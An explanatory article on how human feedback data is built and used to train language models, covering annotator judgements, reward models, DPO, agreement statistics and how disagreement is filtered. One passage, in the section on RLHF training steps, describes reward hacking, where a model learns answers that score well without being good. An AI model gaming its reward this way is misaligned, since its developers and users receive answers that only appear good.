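# Combining Expert Criteria and Annotator Preferences in Human Feedback Data

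## What does human feedback data contain?

Human feedback data is a collection of people's judgements of answers written by language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers use these judgements to train the models. A language model first learns to predict the next word across a vast amount of text, and with only this training it continues text instead of answering. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a model that follows a question about the capital of France with the same question about Germany. Developers can correct much of this by giving the model good answers to imitate. Improving it further is harder, because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary request. However, Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, that people find it far easier to tell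 a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one themselves.

The people who make these judgements are called annotators. Some are crowd workers paid by the task or the hour, and others are specialists such as nurses or programmers. The best-known way to train a model on their judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was central to the first version of ChatGPT in 2022 and is now one of several training stages.

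### A single record

A record starts with a prompt, the request that the model has to answer. Real users write some prompts, and developers pay people to write others. One or more models then write answers. A single model can write several different answers because it draws each word partly at random, a process called sampling. An annotator then reads and judges the answers.

The table shows an invented feedback record for an everyday medical question. It follows the design of *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), an NVIDIA data set. Annotators scored two answers on several criteria, then chose between them and gave a reason.

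| Field | Stored value |
|---|---|
| `prompt` | Can I take ibuprofen and paracetamol together for a headache? |
| `response_1` | Yes, most adults can. In 24 hours, take no more than 4 g of paracetamol and 1.2 g of ibuprofen. Avoid ibuprofen if you have kidney disease or have had a stomach ulcer. |
| `response_2` | Yes, that is fine for most adults, and the two together often work better than either alone. Rest, drink some water, and see a doctor if the headache lasts. |
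| `correctness` (0 to 4) | Response 1: 4. Response 2: 3 |
| `daily_limit_for_both_drugs` (met or not met) | Response 1: met. Response 2: not met |
| `clarity` (0 to 4) | Response 1: 3. Response 2: 4 |
| `overall_preference` (−3 to 3) | −2 |
| `justification` | Response 1 includes the dose limits and a warning about ibuprofen, which matter more than the easier style of Response 2. |

On this scale, −2 means Response 1 is better and −3 means it is much better, while positive numbers indicate a preference for Response 2. The correctness scores follow the wording of *HelpSteer2* (2024), the data set that Wang and colleagues extended. A response can score 4 only if no necessary detail is missing, but it can score 3 with a small gap.

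Several annotators usually judge the same pair. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3*, a public set with 40,476 comparisons, keeps each person's verdict as well as the combined one. In one of its records, the prompt asks for a JavaScript program that scrambles a sentence. Three annotators gave −1, −3 and −2, and the stored overall preference is −2. The data set also includes longer comments on the winning program, which contain details that a single number per pair leaves out. One annotator called the code fully correct, while another found that it inserted the wrong letter between the others. The first annotator noticed that the instruction was ambiguous on this point.

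### What the annotator judges

A criterion is one stated property on which an annotator judges an answer, and a criterion score is the answer's mark on it. The score may be on a scale, like correctness in the table, or a yes or no, like the daily limits. A rubric is a set of criteria for scoring answers to one prompt or one kind of prompt. The criteria often have weights, so that a missing dose limit lowers the overall score more than a clumsy sentence does.

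Other judgements concern the answer as a whole. An overall rating is a single mark for one answer, such as 6 out of 7. An overall preference is a judgement of which answer is better, and the annotator decides what matters. In the table, Response 2 is better on clarity but worse on the daily limits. The −2 records how one annotator resolved that conflict, but it doesn't show how much weight to give clarity relative to dose limits when judging the next pair. A preference is also relative. Lambert cautions that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

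Overall judgements usually reflect some criteria, because annotators work from instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to judge answers for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers asked them to put helpfulness to the user first when judging answers for the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same contractor could therefore prefer different answers to the same risky request under the two sets of instructions.

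### Who judges, and on what kind of question

Feedback can come from experts or lay people, record criterion scores or preferences, and concern factual questions or matters of taste. Each of these distinctions can vary without the others, so experts, criterion scores and factual questions need not go together. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey of the field, therefore separates the form of a judgement from its source. The form may be a choice between two answers, a ranked list, one rating, several ratings or a written comment. The source may be a person, another model or an automatic test.

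In the headache example, a physician could read both answers and pick the one she would rather have her patient see. Her overall preference may draw on expert knowledge that no one has written down as a criterion. Experts can also choose criteria for others to apply. Once a pharmacist has decided that an answer should state a daily limit for both drugs, someone with no medical training can check whether it does just by reading carefully.

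Whether a question is objective depends on the question, not on who judges it. Anyone can look up the maximum dose of paracetamol. There is no such answer to how best to tell your mother about a move abroad, although a family therapist may well have better views on it than most people, and a rubric could still include a criterion for addressing her likely worries. Many prompts have both objective and subjective parts. The headache question has a factual core, but how much reassurance to include is a matter of taste.

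Lay annotators' overall preferences cause the most obvious trouble on factual matters. Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected comparisons for an early assistant at the AI company Anthropic. They told their crowd workers that lying is not helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and found that the workers often preferred answers with web links that did not work. A separate criterion, "every link opens", would have caught this without an expert.

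"Expert" can also mean the developer. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) built a data set of summaries at OpenAI. They defined a good summary by their own judgement and hired annotators only because they could not make all the comparisons themselves. They trained the annotators to agree with them and kept checking that they did. The annotators' overall preferences were in that sense copies of the researchers' preferences, which a reader told only that "humans preferred" one summary would not know.

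### From judgements to a trained model

InstructGPT set the three-step pattern for RLHF. First, contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues trained an existing language model, GPT-3, to imitate those answers. Next, for each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine sampled answers from best to worst. Ranking four answers yields 6 pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36.

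The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. It is itself a language model with a new final layer that produces a score in place of a next word. To connect scores with choices, it relies on the Bradley–Terry model, an older formula for paired comparisons. The formula gives every answer a positive strength and sets the probability that answer A wins at A's share of the combined strength of the two. With a and b as the scores of the two answers, and eᵃ and eᵇ as their strengths, this becomes

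P(A preferred to B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

The right-hand expression is the sigmoid function of the difference a − b, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the reward model gives Response 1 a score of 2.0 and Response 2 a score of 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the probability that an annotator prefers Response 1 is 1 / (1 + 0.223), or about 82%. Equal scores give 50%. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would also give 82%, because only the difference matters, so a single score has no fixed meaning. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. The formula has no terms for correctness or clarity, so if annotators reward those qualities, the reward model has to learn them from which responses the annotators chose.

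In the last step, the language model writes answers to about 31,000 further prompts, and the reward model, rather than a person, scores each one. Reinforcement learning then changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The researchers subtract a penalty from the score as the model drifts from its starting point, because the reward model is only an approximation and training can lead to answers that score well without being good, a problem called reward hacking. Bai and colleagues showed the onset of this problem by splitting their comparisons in half, training a reward model on each half, and then training a language model against only one of the two. Up to about 150,000 training samples, the two reward models' scores roughly agreed. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores on average than the other.

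Developers can also leave out the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which appeared in May 2023, trains the language model directly on the pairs. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against their probabilities under the starting model. DPO is simpler to run than reinforcement learning, though Lambert reports that it usually performs slightly worse.

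Either route can discard much of what annotators recorded. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3* (2025) prepares stored comparisons for DPO and outputs only the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. For the headache record, it would mark Response 1 as chosen and Response 2 as rejected, and drop the criterion scores and the justification. A preference of −1 would produce the same pair as a preference of −3. When the preference is 0, the code uses Response 1 as both the chosen and the rejected answer and logs a warning, since a pair of identical answers gives DPO no training signal. Bai and colleagues also recorded how strongly workers preferred an answer, but for their reward model they left out the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

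The 2026 survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* reports a test on NVIDIA's data in which the annotators' bare choices already held most of the information needed to recover their combined preference, and scores and written reasons added only a little. This is not very surprising, because the target was itself a preference. The test does not show how much the extra fields help with a narrower aim, such as finding the sentence in which a medical answer goes wrong. The survey argues that richer feedback is necessary for such aims.

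### How far annotators agree

Two annotators who choose by coin toss will agree on about half of all pairs, so a raw agreement rate can make annotators look more consistent than they are. Kappa corrects for this by dividing the observed agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two annotators compare 100 pairs of responses, each picks Response 1 half the time, and they agree on 80 pairs. They would agree on 50 by chance, so the gain is 30 out of a possible 50, and kappa is 0.6. Now suppose the same annotators check 100 answers for dangerous advice, each flags 10, and they agree on 90. Raw agreement is higher, but kappa is only 0.44. Two people flagging answers at random at that rate would agree on about 82, nearly all of them answers that neither flagged, so the gain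 is 8 out of a possible 18. This matters especially for criteria, because many of them describe rare faults.

Early data sets reported raw agreement rates. In the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues, hired annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Anthropic's crowd workers agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time. If chance agreement is 50%, 77% corresponds to a kappa of 0.54 and 63% to a kappa of 0.26. The summarisation researchers, who had set the standard themselves, agreed with each other on just 73% of comparisons. This may be the most informative figure, because better training of annotators cannot remove disagreement among the researchers who set the standard.

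Wang and colleagues asked annotators which of two answers was better and by how much, on a scale from −3 to 3. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement between −3 and 3 far more than one between −1 and 1. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw judgements. It rose to 0.843 after the team kept only the three most similar judgements for each pair and dropped pairs on which even those differed by more than two points, and to 0.878 after they removed pairs whose average rounded to zero. This filtering probably does give a reward model cleaner data, but it was almost bound to raise kappa because it removed dissenting judgements. The raw figure of 0.489 is therefore a better measure of how well people agree about answers.

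### From summaries to rubrics

The method grew out of experiments in 2017 in which people compared clips of a program playing Atari games. By 2020, Stiennon and colleagues had given it much of its present form, using 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of their smaller model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had been trained only to imitate examples. Annotators also rated summaries for coverage, accuracy and coherence on 7-point scales, but the researchers used those scores only to evaluate models. Developers of general assistants kept this division in 2022. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rate answers overall from 1 to 7 and answer eleven yes-or-no questions about them, such as whether they contained made-up facts, but trained their reward model only on rankings. At Anthropic,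 Bai and colleagues largely let crowd workers use their own intuitions of "helpful" and "harmful", hoping that variety and quantity would make up for lighter checks.

From 2023, some new data sets made criterion scores central to training. For *HelpSteer* (2023), contractors used written definitions of each rating level to score answers to every prompt on the same five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Rubrics for individual prompts spread from 2025, as developers tried to extend reinforcement learning to requests whose answers no program can check. Lambert reproduces one for a museum curator who wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. Its ten items include hard rules, such as exactly five artefacts, and looser principles, such as engaging language. A language model often writes such a rubric, and a language model also applies it, as an LLM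 judge. Human comparisons remain in use, but outsiders see little of them. As of 2026, according to Lambert, no open model has come with its full human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it, and the largest recent public sets are NVIDIA's. Much of what people outside the large laboratories can measure about such data therefore depends on the choices of one company and its contractors.

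## Whose judgement counts when people disagree?

If three annotators prefer one answer and two prefer the other, the developer has to decide what to store. The two may have been careless, all five may have reported honest differences of taste, or the developer may have its own view and want annotators who share it. How to treat the two dissenting labels depends on why the developer asked people, and published accounts of feedback data seldom give that reason.

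### Three roles for an annotator

Steve Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possible reasons, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

Annotators who extend the designers' judgement answer as the designers would if they had time to read every pair. Designers can overrule a label they dislike, because it was only a guess at their own opinion. Annotators who give evidence know something the designers don't, so designers who ignore them lose information. The evidence can concern a fact, such as whether a claim is true, or the views of a community, such as whether its members find a word offensive. When annotators have authority, their choice binds the designers because of the people they represent, even if the designers think it is mistaken. Coyne doubts that a lone crowd worker ever has this authority, but he thinks a group might if it is a random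 or representative sample of the public and the developer has agreed to abide by its decisions.

Each role calls for a different way of running the annotation.

| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Against the designers' own labels, and against each other | Majority |
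| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Given what you know, is this true? | Against each other | Majority |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither check is suitable | The share of annotators who gave each answer |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither check is suitable | Open; majority rule is the usual starting point |

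Agreement is a sensible check when there is a single right answer, because a dissenting label then suggests that someone got it wrong. In a sample of the public, disagreement is part of what the developer set out to measure, so dismissing the people who disagree makes the sample less representative. The same reasoning applies to combining labels. A developer can reasonably store "false" if seven out of ten annotators call a statement false, but if seven out of ten find it offensive, the 70% figure is more useful than a single label because it records the disagreement.

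Authority is the hardest of these roles to find in practice. One of Coyne's examples is jury learning, a 2022 method that models each annotator separately and lets the user choose which groups should decide, and in what proportion. This fits his account only partly, because whoever picks the jury keeps much of the control that a random draw would remove.

### Why some mixtures fail

A developer who wants several of these things from one group of annotators may find that they conflict. Coyne argues that extension and authority contradict each other. Annotators' authority depends on their independence, which they lose if they are hired because they agree with the designers and overruled when they don't. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because annotators have two different targets. An annotator who thinks a borderline answer is harmless, but suspects that the company would call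 it harmful, can't report both judgements with one click.

He allows an exception where the designers want to follow an outside standard. A developer that wants correct drug doses, whatever its own staff believe about them, should hire pharmacists rather than people who think like its staff. This exception is broad, since most developers presumably want factual answers to be correct regardless of what their staff believe. A judgement can also carry weight both as evidence and as authority. People accept a jury's verdict partly because the jurors are likely to be right and partly because they were selected from the public by chance.

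Coyne describes two problems with an incoherent mixture. First, if the instructions don't specify the standard, some annotators will guess at company policy, others will follow their own conscience, and others will imagine what most people think. The reward model then learns from a mixture of all three, which he suggests may partly explain the low agreement in many data sets. Second, a company can present its annotators as independent experts or as the voice of the public while selecting and correcting them itself. It then appears to share the blame for bad answers without giving up any control.

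His remedy is to split annotation into separate dimensions and give each its own annotators, instructions, checks and way of combining labels. This costs more, and it leaves open how much each dimension should count when they disagree. Coyne replies that any single training score already contains such weights, whether or not anyone chose them deliberately, and that developers can ask who should set them just as they ask who should judge offensiveness. This is reasonable, but people can also disagree about who should set the weights. *HelpSteer2* shows how developers may settle this in practice. To turn criterion scores into one number, the NVIDIA team gave correctness a weight of 0.8, helpfulness 0.65 and coherence 0.45. These weights were not chosen by a group of annotators but because they best separated good answers from bad ones on a public benchmark.

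### A drug dose, a condolence letter and a joke

Whether a stated dose is correct is a question of fact, so the annotators should know about drugs. Majority voting works well here if each annotator is right more often than not. If three pharmacists are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 97% of the time. With three lay annotators who are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35% of the time. Voting therefore can't replace expertise. Annotators who share a misconception can also agree on a wrong label, and a developer can catch these errors by checking a sample of labels against a drug reference.

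The condolence letter fits Coyne's scheme less easily. He treats tone as a matter of style, on which developers may impose their own preference because the product is theirs, but elsewhere he says that a community's beliefs settle whether a tone is culturally appropriate. Both apply to this letter. A company may reasonably decide that its assistant writes plainly unless a user asks for something warmer, and can train annotators to apply that policy. But whether a letter to a mourning family should mention God depends on the family's community, not the company's taste. Neither procedure includes the person who will sign the letter and who knew the deceased. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own data, since their contractors did not write most of the prompts and could misread what the user wanted. For a letter like this, a good criterion might be whether the answer follows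 the details the user supplied, or asks for them if they are missing.

Offensiveness is one of Coyne's examples of a community standard, so for the joke he would have the developer ask a representative sample and keep the percentages. But an average can hide the views of the people who matter most. Suppose the joke is about a group that makes up 5% of the population, and that 90% of its members find the joke offensive, compared with 10% of everyone else. About 14% of a representative sample will call it offensive, so a majority vote will easily approve it. Coyne's account allows giving such a group more weight, and Ouyang and colleagues suggest the same for text that mainly affects a minority. Whether the assistant should tell the joke is also a separate question from how offensive people find it. A developer could accept the 14% as evidence and still want a body with some public authority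 to set the rule.

### Two policies from 2022

InstructGPT is Coyne's main example of extension. He quotes its developers at OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues, who wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, because they wrote the labelling instructions and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. The quotation is accurate but selective, because in the same passage they also name the preferences of the contractors and of the customers whose prompts they used.

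The screening fits Coyne's reading better. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and the researchers compared both with their own labels, aiming for at least 75% agreement. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, for which the researchers wanted an average mark of 6 out of 7. Candidates then named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. Coyne sees the attention to sensitive speech as a sign of confusion, since the researchers were seeking knowledge they lacked. But they wanted contractors who were alert to the preferences of different groups, which seems to fall under his own exception.

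The instructions for the final evaluations defined "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless" with examples. They allowed helpfulness to outweigh the other two only if one answer was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as therapy, loans, or medical or legal advice. These rules set out the company's preferences in detail, but for borderline cases the instructions told contractors to consider their own, by asking themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

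Coyne argues that an annotator would not know whose idea of "harmless" to apply. But all 19 contractors who answered a survey agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do, 11 of them strongly. This does not refute Coyne, because two people can each find an instruction clear and read it differently.

The effect of the screening is also uncertain. The screened contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a separate, unscreened group agreed 77.3% of the time. Agreement among contractors is also a poor measure of how well they applied the researchers' judgement. If two people each match the researchers on 75% of choices between two answers, and their departures are independent, they will match each other on only 62.5%. An agreement rate of 73% could mean that contractors matched the researchers on about 84% of pairs, or that they shared opinions the researchers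 did not hold. The InstructGPT contractors also had no claim to authority as representatives of the public. Of the survey respondents, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and none was 65 or older.

Anthropic's policy in the same year was nearly the opposite. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the researchers did not filter workers by agreement. They guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations with the model would also judge its answers well, so they checked samples of the workers' writing. Coyne classes this as evidence, with good writing as the qualification, and the researchers did appeal to the "wisdom of the crowd". However, when they reviewed their most prolific workers, about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data.

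Coyne also quotes the researchers as saying that they let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves because they wanted to test training techniques, not define those words. The policy therefore looks more like a decision to leave the question for later than a considered trust in the workers' knowledge. The researchers say they set up their Slack channel to ensure fair pay and hear about problems, so Coyne seems mistaken when he criticizes it as a place to discuss hard cases, where the researchers' opinions would dilute the workers' own.

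One result gives some support for using crowd workers' judgements. On about 320 test comparisons, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowd workers did, although its final training used only the crowd workers' choices. Some of the workers' disagreement with the researchers may therefore have been random error, which partly cancels out when a model learns from thousands of labels. An earlier round of preference training on other data may also have helped the model.

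### What raised agreement in HelpSteer2

NVIDIA's researchers treated agreement as a measure of quality. For *HelpSteer2*, at least three annotators scored each answer from 0 to 4 on five criteria. Two more scored it if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. The table gives the weighted kappa at three stages.

| Criterion | Mean score | Standard deviation | Kappa at first | Kappa after improvements | Final kappa | Estimated gap between two annotators |
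|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.87 | 1.27 | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 0.89 |
| Correctness | 2.96 | 1.27 | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 0.88 |
| Coherence | 3.64 | 0.65 | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.88 |
| Complexity | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.95 |
| Verbosity | 2.00 | 0.76 | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.86 |

Clearer guidelines, for example on how to judge helpfulness when the prompt is unclear, account for part of the rise from 0.465 to 0.706. But the team had also kept only the three closest annotations for each answer and removed annotators who often disagreed with the others, so nobody can tell from these figures how much the guidelines contributed. The team then dropped prompts on which the remaining helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, which raised the figure to 0.791. This last step raised kappa by about 0.08 for helpfulness and correctness, which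 are almost perfectly correlated in this data, but by about 0.01 for complexity and verbosity. In all, the team and its contractor discarded about half of the annotations.

Guidelines can also raise agreement by turning a matter of taste into a rule. In one of NVIDIA's worked examples, the prompt asks whether a paragraph contains religious comments, yes or no. The answer "No" gets 4 for helpfulness, while a full sentence with the same content gets 3. Plenty of people would prefer the sentence, but an annotator who has studied the example will give it the lower score. In Coyne's terms, that annotator is extending NVIDIA's judgement.

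Coherence still reached only 0.428. One possible reason is that most answers were coherent, so the scores bunched near the top of the scale. This can lower kappa even if annotators are just as careful, for the same reason that agreement on rare faults produces a low kappa. The weighted version compares the average squared gap between two annotators' scores with the gap expected by chance. If both annotators' scores have the same mean and a variance of σ², the chance gap is 2σ², and

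kappa = 1 − (observed squared gap) / 2σ².

When the scores hardly vary, the denominator is small, and even modest disagreement pulls kappa down.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how far apart two annotators' scores typically were. The released scores are averages of about three annotators, so individual scores vary more than the table shows. If kappa approximates the correlation between annotators, the variance of individual scores is the published variance times 3 / (1 + 2 × kappa). For coherence this is 0.421 × 3 / 1.856, or 0.68. The mean squared gap between two annotators' scores is then 2 × 0.68 × (1 − 0.428), or 0.78, and its square root is 0.88 points. The same calculation gives 0.89 for helpfulness and similar values for the other criteria. By this estimate, annotators disagreed about coherence by about as many points as they did about helpfulness, and kappa differs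 almost entirely because coherence scores have a narrower range.

Scores can also fall in a narrow range without bunching near the top. Complexity scores cluster around 1.7, and their kappa is almost the same as that for coherence. A narrow range doesn't make the coherence scores more useful, either. If annotators typically differ by 0.9 points on answers that barely differ in coherence, their scores are of little help in judging which of two answers is more coherent.

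### Filtering five labels

For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues filtered overall preferences in a similar way. Suppose five annotators compare two condolence letters, one restrained and one warm, on the scale from −3 (the restrained letter is much better) to 3 (the warm letter is much better). They give −3, −2, −2, 2 and 3.

The procedure first keeps the three labels closest to each other, here −3, −2 and −2. It would drop the pair from the data set if these labels were more than two points apart, but they are only one point apart. It then averages them to −2.33 and rounds to −2. If the average had rounded to 0, the procedure would also have dropped the pair. The data set therefore records the restrained letter as better, and the reward model trains on that choice.

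The filter in the first step produces a clear preference even though two of the five annotators preferred the other letter, one of them strongly. The average of all five labels is −0.4, which rounds to 0, so without the filter the pair would have counted as too uncertain to use.

This is bound to happen often with five labels. The scale has no zero, so at least three of the five must fall on the same side, where they can't be more than two points apart. Even −3, −3, −3, 3 and 3 would pass, with a stored value of −3 and perfect agreement among the remaining labels. The limit on spread can remove a pair only if it has fewer than five labels. Wang and colleagues give the example of −3, −1, 2 and 3, where the closest three labels still span four points. The rule about zero removes mild splits such as −1, −1 and 1. The two rules removed 10% and 22% of the pairs and left 7,118. Kappa rose to 0.878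 because of these removals and the loss of dissenting labels from the remaining pairs.

### Taste or noise

If the two annotators who chose the warm letter would rather receive it, their labels are accurate, and deleting them misreports what people like. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) makes the broader objection that when people disagree for good reasons, the method of combining their labels determines which interpretations reach the model. It cites earlier work in which majority voting under-represented some social groups. The problem can persist even among experts. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), on safety tests of mental health answers, traces disagreement to differing frameworks and norms rather than demographic differences. Adding annotators would measure such a split more precisely but would not resolve it. NVIDIA's researchers partly accept the objection. In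 *HelpSteer2*, they allowed ratings to differ by up to two points because some disagreement comes from personal preference rather than misunderstanding.

The HelpSteer2 paper argues for filtering on the grounds that reward models learn badly from noisy labels. Its evidence comes mainly from RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with a known better answer, and especially from a category that tests whether a reward model can tell a great answer from a merely good one. Random guessing would score about 50% in this category. Llama 3 70B, an open language model from Meta, scored 54.6% after training on Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, 59.7% after training on the original HelpSteer, which had one annotator per answer, and 80.3% after training on HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 has only about 10,000 pairs, compared with more than 160,000 in Anthropic's set.

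This is a large difference, but filtering is not the only possible cause. HelpSteer2 also had different prompts, answers from stronger models and more annotators. The difference also depends on the test. On an optional section of RewardBench built from older collections of human preferences, the HelpSteer2 model scored 66.5%, slightly below the same model trained on Anthropic's data (68.8%) or on the original HelpSteer (67.7%). NVIDIA's researchers set this section aside, arguing that it favours models trained on the same collections and probably contains many labelling errors. They may be right, but the lower score is also what one would expect if filtering mainly helps a reward model with clear cases and does little to help it predict what ordinary people will prefer, whether or not they agree with each other.

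*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that, in early experiments, reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to pick up accidental cues such as text formatting. This makes sense, because if half the annotators like warm letters and half like restrained ones, warmth doesn't predict which letter is preferred, and the model relies on whatever else happens to differ between the answers. The researchers found that they could avoid such conflicts by writing down in advance which preference each pair was about. One letter can then be labelled better for a close friend and the other better for a colleague without contradiction. This keeps more of the disagreement than deleting labels does, and is similar to Coyne's advice to separate the dimensions.

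Some labels, though, may express no preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a range from stable preferences, through weak ones that depend on how the question is worded, to answers that people give only because they were asked. It argues that developers should find out where a label falls on this range before deciding how to combine it with others. HelpSteer2-Preference probably contains labels of every kind, because Wang and colleagues offered no "equally good" option, hoping that annotators would look harder for small differences. Annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, and the imbalance was especially large among slight preferences. The researchers suggest that people may favour what they read last. However, stronger models may have written more of the second responses, and the separate helpfulness scores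 also tend to be higher for the second response. Showing the same person the same pair again in the opposite order would help to distinguish these explanations.

Developers can also postpone the decision by keeping every label. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends releasing individual annotations so that others can train reward models representing a range of preferences. It reports that an update to HelpSteer2 includes these annotations. A researcher who distrusts the filter can apply a different one.

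### Discretion when principles conflict

Written principles reduce disagreement only if they settle which answer is better. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how often they do. They took 21 principles, including "be helpful", "reject cruelty" and "protect free speech", from an earlier project that had gathered such rules from the public. For each pair of answers, the language model GPT-4o judged which one followed each principle better, or whether neither did. The pairs came from two safety data sets, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's 2022 comparisons and Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF.

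A pair of answers falls into one of three classes. There is consensus if at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other. There is conflict if two principles favour different answers, as when "take an aspirin" is more helpful but "see a doctor" refers the user to an expert. There is indifference if no principle favours either answer. Annotators have to use discretion only in cases of conflict or indifference, because in cases of consensus the principles already determine the choice.

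Principles conflicted in only 15 to 20% of pairs. In those pairs, annotators of the Anthropic data most often sided with principles against conspiracy theories, cruelty, and racism and sexism, and least often with helpfulness, obedience and free speech, but they didn't side with any principle every time. This pattern fits a data set about avoiding harm. It also shows that a developer can recover and inspect a rough ranking of principles from annotators' choices alone.

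Even where the principles agreed, human labels went against the consensus in 28.9% of cases in the Anthropic data. In the Peking data, they did so in 14.4% of cases for general preferences, 14.0% for judgements of safety and 20.0% for judgements of helpfulness. Buyl and colleagues call this arbitrary discretion. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes such labels as misreadings of the principles or failures to consider them, and concludes that the written principles can differ considerably from those that annotators enforce.

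Both descriptions are too harsh on the annotators, who had never seen these 21 principles. Anthropic's crowd workers were following their own idea of harm, as the researchers had asked. The measurement also depends on how GPT-4o interprets each principle, as Buyl and colleagues acknowledge. Because GPT-4o had supplied the consensus, it went against it less than 1% of the time when choosing between the answers as an annotator. Two other strong models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, went against it in 9.3% and 15.6% of cases on the Anthropic data. Some of the 28.9% therefore probably reflects reasonable disagreement about what the principles mean.

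Reward models learn much of this discretion from the labels. Buyl and colleagues trained two reward models on the Anthropic comparisons, and the models went against the consensus in 21.8% and 22.9% of cases, somewhat less often than the annotators did.

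## How do experts write criteria, and how are answers scored on them?

Principles such as "be helpful" leave a lot to the judgment of the person applying them. Developers can reduce the need for judgment by breaking "a good answer" into criteria. Some write one short list of general qualities and have annotators score every answer on it. Others have experts write a separate rubric for each prompt, listing the points that a good answer contains. A general list takes little work to write and gives scores that developers can compare across prompts, but its criteria have to fit a poem as well as a tax question. A rubric for a single prompt can include details such as the maximum dose of a drug, but someone who knows the dose has to write it.

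### One list for every prompt

NVIDIA's *HelpSteer* uses a general list of five attributes, and annotators score each answer from 0 to 4 on each attribute. *HelpSteer* argues that earlier preference data did not specify what made one answer better than another, so a model could learn an accidental pattern, such as that longer answers win.

| Attribute | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 4 |
|---|---|---|
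| Helpfulness | Misses what the user wanted | Does exactly what the user wanted |
| Correctness | Everything is wrong, or the answer does not attempt the task | Everything is right, and no necessary detail is missing |
| Coherence | Nobody could understand it | Clear and consistent throughout |
| Complexity | A child could follow it | It takes an expert to write it |
| Verbosity | As short as it could be | Long or wordy for what the prompt asks |

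A higher score is better only for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. Complexity and verbosity describe an answer's style, and the best score for them depends on the user. The guidelines also define verbosity relative to the prompt, so a paragraph can count as brief if the prompt requests an essay and wordy if it asks a yes-or-no question.

About 200 annotators in the United States scored the answers through Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Candidates took an English test and an introductory course, which ended with a trial on 35 sample answers. The guidelines defined every level of every attribute and included five prompts with scored answers. One prompt is a request for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light. An answer that only copies the passage's first sentence gets 4 for coherence, 1 for correctness and 0 for helpfulness. The copied sentence is true, so the correctness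 score is low because the answer doesn't summarize the passage. At least two people reviewed each annotation, and NVIDIA then checked the data itself, which left 37,120 scored answers.

Annotators scored each answer separately. The developers preferred this to comparing pairs because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of answers. It saves less work than that suggests, since a single ranking, like those for InstructGPT, gives a preference for every pair, and every *HelpSteer* answer needed five scores. A better argument for separate scoring is that it can record that two answers are both bad. The drawback is that strict and lenient annotators use the scale differently, which matters less in a direct comparison because the same person judges both answers.

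### What the five scores have in common

Overall helpfulness correlated most strongly with correctness (0.85), followed by coherence (0.63), verbosity (0.26) and complexity (0.24). The developers also fitted a weighted sum of these four scores to predict helpfulness, and it explained 73.0% of the variance.

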